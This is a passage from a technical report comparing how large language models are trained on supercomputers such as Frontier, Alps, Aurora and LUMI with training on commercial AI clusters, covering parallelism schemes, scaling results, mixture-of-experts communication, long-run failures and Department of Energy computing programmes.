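- Allocation in either case: about 68 million node-hours, 34 times the 2 million at the top of INCITE's expected range.

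If the measured speed includes repeated forward passes, these times become 27 years and 13 months, respectively. Lockwood's estimate of up to 146 days on the whole machine is shorter, even though it covers training on 30 trillion tokens, because it assumes every chip runs at its peak speed.

Ten updates are also too few to show whether training would stay stable. The recipe uses fp16, a 16-bit number format with a narrow range. The developers of AxoNN, another training program, chose bf16, which covers the same range as 32-bit numbers, because fp16 has a record of numerical instability in language models. They also replaced Megatron-LM's model code after running into training instabilities with it on Frontier.

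### Why more copies of the model are not enough

A more basic problem with the ten-month figure is the batch size it implies. Frontier's 9,408 nodes could hold 147 copies of the model. At 1,600 sequences of 2,048 tokens per copy, the global batch would be about 480 million tokens, 30 times the largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in the training of an open-source model (16 million tokens). Training with very large batches can diverge, meaning that the error rises instead of falling, and they named this risk as a major challenge in using much of Frontier. Google had used a batch of 417 million tokens on its own chips, but that was also a speed test.

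Keeping the batch at 16 million tokens would slow the pipeline instead. By calculation, each of the 147 copies would get about 54 micro-batches, fewer than its 64 stages, and the GPUs would be idle more than half the time. Training would take about 21 months instead of ten, even if communication took no time. Dash and colleagues also found that GPUs run much faster with at least one sequence each. A batch of 8,000 sequences is enough for only about a tenth of Frontier's GCDs. They concluded that either large-batch training has to improve or the model has to run well with a smaller batch per copy.

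### AxoNN on 32,768 GCDs

*Democratizing AI* describes AxoNN, a system from a team led by the University of Maryland. Instead of a pipeline, AxoNN combines data parallelism with a three-way division of each matrix multiplication, based on an algorithm from 1995.

A layer multiplies a matrix of inputs, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights. AxoNN arranges the GPUs that share a copy of the model in a three-dimensional grid. GPUs along the first axis take different tokens. GPUs along the second take different columns of the weight matrix and produce different parts of the output. GPUs along the third take different rows of the weights and the matching columns of the input, and an all-reduce sums their partial results. GPUs that differ only in their tokens need the same block of weights, so each stores a slice and gathers the rest before multiplying, as in FSDP. Separate copies of the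 model form the fourth dimension.

AxoNN has no pipeline stages to keep busy, so it does not need a long queue of micro-batches, but it has to communicate more often. Its largest run on Frontier had a global batch of 16.8 million tokens, or 512 tokens per GCD, compared with 6,400 per GCD in Dash and colleagues' largest run.

There are many ways to arrange thousands of GPUs in such a grid. DeepHyper had to run each combination to measure its speed, but AxoNN's developers wrote formulas to predict how long communication would take in each arrangement, then tested only the most promising ones. In tests on Perlmutter, an Nvidia-based supercomputer in California, nine of the formulas' top ten arrangements were among the ten fastest. On Frontier, the three-way division and a well-chosen grid cut the time per batch by 13 to 45% compared with a more conventional mix of tensor and sharded data parallelism.

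AMD's mathematics library was a less obvious bottleneck. It uses different code depending on whether a program passes a matrix as stored or transposed (with rows and columns swapped). In the 320-billion-parameter model, one multiplication ran at 6% of peak while others reached 55%. AxoNN now times each multiplication in three forms during the first batch and keeps the fastest. This made the slow multiplication nearly eight times faster and cut the computing time per batch from 30.1 to 13.19 seconds. For smaller models, the gain was 2 to 4%.

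AxoNN also overlaps communication with computation. It gathers the next layer's weights while the current layer is still running, and waits for the combined gradients only after the backward pass has finished. For an 80-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GCDs, this overlap cut the time per batch by about a fifth.

The developers tested weak scaling by enlarging the model in step with the number of GPUs, with ten batches per test:

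| GCDs | Parameters | Total speed (PFLOP/s) | Percentage of peak | Weak-scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 billion | 40.4 | 41.1% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 40 billion | 295.9 | 37.6% | 91% |
| 8,192 | 80 billion | 571.4 | 36.3% | 88.3% |
| 16,384 | 160 billion | 1,019.9 | 32.4% | 79% |
| 32,768 | 320 billion | 1,381.0 | 22.0% | 53.5% |

The fastest run reached 1.381 exaflop/s on 4,096 nodes, about 44% of Frontier's nodes. The last doubling of the GPU count raised total speed by only 35%.

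One likely reason is the way RCCL moves data. Singh, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found in *The Big Send-off* that RCCL gathers weights and distributes combined gradients by passing messages around a ring of GPUs. Among 2,048 GPUs this takes 2,047 steps, each with its own starting delay. Recursive doubling, in which the data each GPU holds doubles at every step, needs only 11. Their replacement library, PCCL, uses rings inside each node and can use recursive doubling between nodes. On 2,048 GCDs it gathered data up to 33 times faster than RCCL.

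The gain was smaller in actual training, where PCCL made ZeRO-3 runs of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models 3.3 to 4.9 times faster on 2,048 GCDs. With RCCL, training was slower on 1,024 GCDs than on 512. The tests stopped at 2,048 GCDs, so they do not show how much of the lost speed PCCL would recover at 32,768. AxoNN's grid also keeps each communicating group smaller than the whole machine, which limits the slowdown from long rings.

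AxoNN's developers used their measurements to project how long training on 2 trillion tokens would take. For an 80-billion-parameter model, the time falls from 50 months on 128 GCDs to 25.5 days on 8,192. For a 640-billion-parameter model, it falls from 14 years on 512 GCDs to 15 months on 8,192. *Democratizing AI* gives a strong-scaling efficiency above 90% for both. That figure is correct for the smaller model, but for the larger one, 16 times as many GCDs shorten the run only 11-fold, an efficiency of about 70%. On 8,192 GCDs, training the smaller model would take about 630,000 node-hours, which a single INCITE award could cover, and training the larger one would take about 11 million.

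Training an 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in the projected 25.5 days would require about 436 PFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, roughly three quarters of the 571 PFLOP/s reported in the table. This ratio is expected if the reported speed includes the forward passes that checkpointing repeats.

The same team used AxoNN to study how readily models memorize their training data, continuing the training of existing models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles. The team trained the models on groups of 200 articles for one, four or six passes and held out a control group. An article counted as memorized if the model could reproduce its last 50 tokens exactly. After six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorized under 1% of the articles on average, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorized 47% and 67%. The 70-billion-parameter models memorized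 about 5% after a single pass, so removing duplicates from the training data would not fully prevent copying. The 405-billion-parameter model could already reproduce the endings of over 10% of the control articles, but it memorized new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, perhaps because the team used the same training settings for every size. Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation so that the model never learns to predict them, reduced memorization to about the control group's level.

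### A trillion parameters with less arithmetic

Oak Ridge later returned to trillion-parameter models, this time with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces arithmetic but adds communication, because tokens have to travel to the GPUs that hold their experts and back. *Piper* (Dash and Wang, 2026) uses pipeline stages to keep each layer's experts within a small group of GPUs, ideally a single node, so that most of this traffic stays on fast links.

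Piper ran a model with 1.7 trillion parameters on 1,024 GCDs at 33 TFLOP/s each, about 17% of peak. Efficiency on 1,024 GCDs was 73% of that on 64, with the number of experts increasing in step with the number of GPUs. The model has 256 experts per layer and uses two for each token, so about 17 billion parameters are active. At that speed, training it on 20 trillion tokens would by calculation take about 2.1 million node-hours, compared with 68 million for the dense trillion-parameter model. The 2.1 million node-hours would be close to the largest allocation INCITE tells applicants to expect, but the run would occupy 128 nodes for almost two years. A sparse model is also usually less capable than a dense one with the same total number of parameters. Piper's run, too, was only a speed test.

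## How supercomputers compare with commercial AI clusters

The Oak Ridge team's trillion-parameter test ran at 32% of peak on 3,072 GCDs. A 2021 test of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, with a model of the same size on 3,072 Nvidia A100s, reached 52%, according to *Democratizing AI*. Each A100 sustained about 163 TFLOP/s, 2.7 times as much as a GCD. The A100's higher peak (312 TFLOP/s against 191.5) accounts for a factor of 1.6, and its higher efficiency for another 1.6. The Nvidia test also used a batch only a third as large, which should have made it harder to keep the pipeline busy. MegaScale, a training system from TikTok's owner ByteDance, reached 55% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 A100s, so high efficiency was possible on four times as many A100s.

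### How much of the gap is the chip

A manufacturer's peak is the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time, and even a plain matrix multiplication falls short of it. AxoNN's developers measured the shortfall by multiplying large square matrices on a single GPU. An A100 reached 280 TFLOP/s, or 90% of its peak, but a GCD reached only 125 TFLOP/s, or 65%. Relative to these measured limits, the Nvidia trillion-parameter test ran at 58% and the Oak Ridge test at 49%, which narrows the gap between them from 20 percentage points to nine.

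AxoNN also allows a closer comparison, because its developers trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs of three supercomputers. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

| | Perlmutter (A100) | Frontier (GCD) | Alps (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised peak per GPU (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 191.5 | 989 |
| Limit in plain matrix multiplication (TFLOP/s) | 280 | 125 | 813 |
| Total training speed (PFLOP/s) | 620.1 | 295.9 | 1,095.8 |
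| Percentage of advertised peak | 48.5% | 37.6% | 27.0% |
| Percentage of measured limit | 53.9% | 57.9% | 33.0% |
| Network bandwidth per GPU (GB/s) | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Bandwidth per TFLOP/s of measured limit (GB/s) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

All three machines have four Slingshot links per node, but eight GCDs share them on Frontier, while each GPU on Perlmutter and Alps has its own. Measured against the speed its chips can reach in practice, Frontier was slightly more efficient than Perlmutter. Alps, in Switzerland, had the lowest percentages, probably because its H100s calculate about three times as fast as A100s but have no more bandwidth for exchanging results. Alps was still 3.7 times as fast as Frontier, so percentage of peak is a poor guide to which machine will train a model fastest, though it is useful for finding waste on a single machine.

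AMD's newer chips appear to have caught up with Nvidia's. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) compared the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, with Nvidia's H100 by continuing to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each with the same software. At the larger node counts, the AMD nodes matched or slightly outpaced the Nvidia ones. The tests stopped at 32 nodes and used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Frontier's MI250X does not support.

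### Fast links, slow links and mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models do much less arithmetic for each byte they send than the dense models in these tests, so the network matters more for them. On Frontier, the fastest links inside a node carry data eight times as fast as a link between nodes. *X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) gives a ratio of about three for clusters of Nvidia's DGX computers. That seems too low for a standard DGX H100, whose specifications give about 450 GB/s inside a node and 50 GB/s per GPU between nodes. The DGX H100's links between nodes are still much faster than Frontier's, which give each GCD 12.5 GB/s when all eight in a node communicate at once.

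Moving tokens to their experts and back takes two all-to-all exchanges per layer, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, and the backward pass needs two more. Recent models in the style of DeepSeek-MoE increase this traffic by replacing a few large experts with many small ones and sending each token to more of them, typically eight out of 256 instead of one or two. The amount of arithmetic stays about the same.

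Many of the token copies sent between nodes are unnecessary. Existing programs send one copy of a token for each chosen expert, even when several of those experts are on the same node. If a model picks eight of 256 experts at random and the experts are spread across two nodes, almost every token needs both nodes. Two copies would be enough, so the other six, or 75%, are duplicates. With four nodes, a token needs 3.6 of them on average, and 55% of the copies are duplicates. Yuan and colleagues measured nearly the same shares, with up to 75.1% duplicates in the worst case and 54.8% on four nodes.

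X-MoE sends a single "pilot" copy to each node that needs the token, along with a short list of the experts that should receive it. The node makes the other copies and distributes them over its fast internal links. It then combines its experts' results and returns a single result. In the four-node test, this cut communication time between nodes by 52.5% and made the whole dispatch step 1.55 times as fast. The benefit depends on keeping the experts on a few nodes, because by the same calculation only about 9% of the copies are duplicates when the experts occupy 32 nodes.

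Memory was the other obstacle. Earlier programs reserve a fixed number of slots for each expert and fill the empty ones with zeros, which take up memory and network bandwidth. X-MoE stores only real tokens, which reduced the memory for one layer's activations from 2.81 GB to 1.21 GB per GPU in a 201-billion-parameter model. It also splits tokens across GPUs where tensor parallelism would otherwise duplicate them.

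With these changes, Yuan and colleagues ran a 545-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GCDs, ten times as large as earlier programs could fit. The run reached 10.44 PFLOP/s in total, or about 10 TFLOP/s per GCD, which is 5% of peak. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take more than six months. Beyond 256 GPUs, some all-to-all exchanges took over ten times as long as average. The team attributed these delays to traffic between racks and congestion from other users' jobs. Piper, Oak Ridge's later system, reached 33 TFLOP/s per GCD on the same number of GCDs, but its model used two experts per token instead of eight.

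Intel's engineers chose nearly the opposite remedy on Argonne's Aurora. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues kept each group of experts on one node and sent every token to all 12 of the node's GPUs, whether or not every GPU needed it. This moved more data than an all-to-all exchange but took less time, because Intel's communication library handles regular traffic better than irregular traffic.

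### Three months on Alps

Speed tests last minutes, so they miss many faults that appear only over weeks. The best-documented long training run on a shared supercomputer produced Apertus, an open multilingual model with 70 billion parameters. Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained it in 2025 on Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 modules, each with one H100 GPU. The run took about three months and over 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at a time, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

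The final speed was about 723 tokens per second per GPU, or roughly 304 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, which is 31% of peak. At that rate, 6 million GPU hours are enough to process about 15 trillion tokens. AxoNN's measurements on Frontier suggest that the same training would take five and a half months on 8,192 GCDs and use 4.1 million node-hours, about twice the most that INCITE tells applicants to expect.

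Early runs on Alps were erratic, with frequent restarts. Coles and colleagues traced the trouble to several layers of the system:

- **Network:** small control messages got stuck behind bulk data when the network was busy. The engineers changed libfabric, the software that connects programs to Slingshot, so that these messages travelled in the proper traffic class. They also merged many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones, because each exchange has a fixed starting delay.
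- **Operating system and drivers:** a timing bug in the Linux kernel crashed nodes. Linux's developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it, so the engineers worked around it in Nvidia's driver. Another bug left cached files in GPU memory, and jobs ran out of space. CSCS began to check that at least 90% of a node's GPU memory was free before a job could start.
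- **Compiler:** a fault in Nvidia's runtime compiler made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup. A newer version of the library fixed it.
- **Storage:** other users' jobs slowed the shared file system, and training speed fell with it. The engineers moved the 63 TB of training data to flash storage and wrote checkpoints to hard disks, which suit long sequential writes. They also moved temporary compiled code into each node's own memory.

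The storage trouble came most directly from sharing the machine. Sharing also partly explains the old kernel, since a centre with many kinds of users has more to test before it upgrades. The driver and compiler faults were in Nvidia's and Linux's software, and a company using the same versions could have hit them too. Coles and colleagues draw only a general contrast between commercial operators' uniform, single-purpose clusters and machines that must support many sciences. They do not compare failure rates.

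Preparing the training data also caused problems for other users. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours but put so much load on storage that other users temporarily lost access. When researchers used Alps to check websites' rules on crawling, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack, and CSCS risked having its addresses blocked for everyone. Apertus also had to compete for the machine with work for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, and a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling system.

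But a shared machine can also give a project extra nodes when it needs them. CSCS can reassign nodes between groups of users by changing labels in its management software, and it temporarily gave Apertus more nodes to meet the release deadline. Training still had to run as a chain of jobs, as it would on Frontier, and the scheduler allowed only one job in the chain to run at a time. The program saved a checkpoint at the end of each job and also every 250 updates, or about every 24 minutes on 4,096 GPUs.

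A bug from a later stage of training shows why small tests miss such faults. When the team tuned Apertus with reinforcement learning, programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port and failed. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale. If each of 256 nodes has that chance of failing, at least one will fail in about 78% of attempts (1 − 0.994²⁵⁶), which is the rate Coles and colleagues report.

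### Models finished on Aurora and LUMI

Intel's Mula work on Aurora includes a finished model and large speed tests. Vooturi and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, using 3,072 GPUs. It averaged 67.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token. OLMoE, which has the same design as the Mula model but trained for 1.3 passes over the same data instead of one, averaged 68.5%. The small gap between the Mula and OLMoE scores is good evidence that the software on Aurora trains models correctly.

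The largest Mula model has 220 billion parameters but was trained on only 100 billion tokens, because the team wanted to show that it could train a model of that size. It then increased the number of GPUs from 384 to 12,288, almost a tenth of Aurora, and kept about 90% of the original speed per GPU. The global batch size grew with the number of GPUs, so this was weak scaling. Vooturi and colleagues give no speed in FLOP/s, so the result cannot be compared with Frontier's percentages of peak.

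The Mula training runs kept spare nodes in reserve and automatically replaced nodes that failed. A crashed node is easy to detect, but a faulty one can keep running and produce invalid numbers that spread to the whole model and its checkpoints. Each GPU therefore checked its own loss and gradients for invalid values, and if it found any, the run restarted without that node. The program alternated between two checkpoint files, so a crash while writing one left the other intact. It also kept older copies of the weights alone, which take an eighth of the space of a full checkpoint, so that training could resume from an earlier point if it went wrong.

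LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, is a closer match for Frontier because it has the same MI250X cards, and two projects there show that these cards can handle long training runs. The Allen Institute for AI used LUMI to train a version of its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on at least 2 trillion tokens, and a parallel run on Nvidia A100s gave nearly identical benchmark results. The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku used LUMI to train Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens of Finnish, English and code.

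The formula of six operations per parameter and token puts these models on one scale. For mixture-of-experts models, only the parameters active for each token count:

| Model | Machine | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula, 220 billion | Aurora | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Mula, 7 billion | Aurora | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
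| FORGE-L | Frontier | 22.4 billion | 257 billion | 3.5 × 10²² |
| Poro | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Apertus | Alps | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Commercial cluster | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Apertus took about 180 times as much arithmetic as FORGE-L, and Meta's largest model of 2024 took six times as much again.

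### Size and access

Frontier's 75,264 GCDs have a combined 16-bit peak of 14.4 exaflop/s. Coles and colleagues describe announced data centres with around 100,000 GPUs and power needs approaching a gigawatt. The analysis they cite is from 2024, so 100,000 is a low figure for the largest sites of 2026. 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 99 exaflop/s, almost seven times Frontier's. The ratio is nearly nine when calculated from the two chips' measured limits instead of their theoretical peaks.

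The difference in access is larger. At peak speed, an INCITE award of 2 million node-hours provides 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of what Llama 3.1's training took. The 100,000 H100s could do the same amount of computation in 31 hours, and a company that owns them can train one model on them for months.

Speed tests leave out the time that jobs spend waiting in a queue. Kotevska and colleagues describe a project that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model across Frontier, Aurora and two other Energy Department machines at once. Training went smoothly with 64 nodes reserved at each site. In a smaller trial without reservations, waiting times varied unpredictably and could take up most of the total training time. The project used federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the updated model. Three nuclear weapons laboratories now use a similar method to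 train on proprietary data, using machines that include El Capitan. A larger commercial cluster elsewhere is little help for data that cannot leave a laboratory.

### Lux and Genesis-Science-1

The Energy Department is now buying machines that more closely resemble commercial clusters. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) announced Lux, an AI cluster at Oak Ridge, in October 2025 and planned to deploy it in early 2026. AMD is sharing the cost, according to OLCF. Lux has AMD's MI355X GPUs, each with 288 GB of memory, four and a half times as much as one of Frontier's GCDs. A model that needs 250 GCDs to hold its training state would need 56 MI355Xs. Lux will use Oracle's cloud software and will both train models and run finished ones, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). Lockwood lists Lux's network as AMD's Pensando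 Ethernet, whereas Frontier uses Slingshot.

Lux came later than planned. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gave October 2026 as the expected start for funded projects, with Discovery to follow in 2028. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November. In *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, Amir (2026) described it as live.

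Lux is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The programme had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and its first 278 projects by July 2026, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Companies will provide some of its computing, including Microsoft, which is contributing $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years.

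Oak Ridge's staff trained FORGE on their own machine. For Genesis-Science-1, the programme's first open-weight model, Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) makes the company responsible for training the model and securing the computing power. The national laboratories supply scientific data, set research tasks and check the results. Neither Arcee nor the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) named a training site when they announced the model, though both invited infrastructure providers to offer additional capacity. This arrangement suggests a commercial cluster but does not rule out a government machine.
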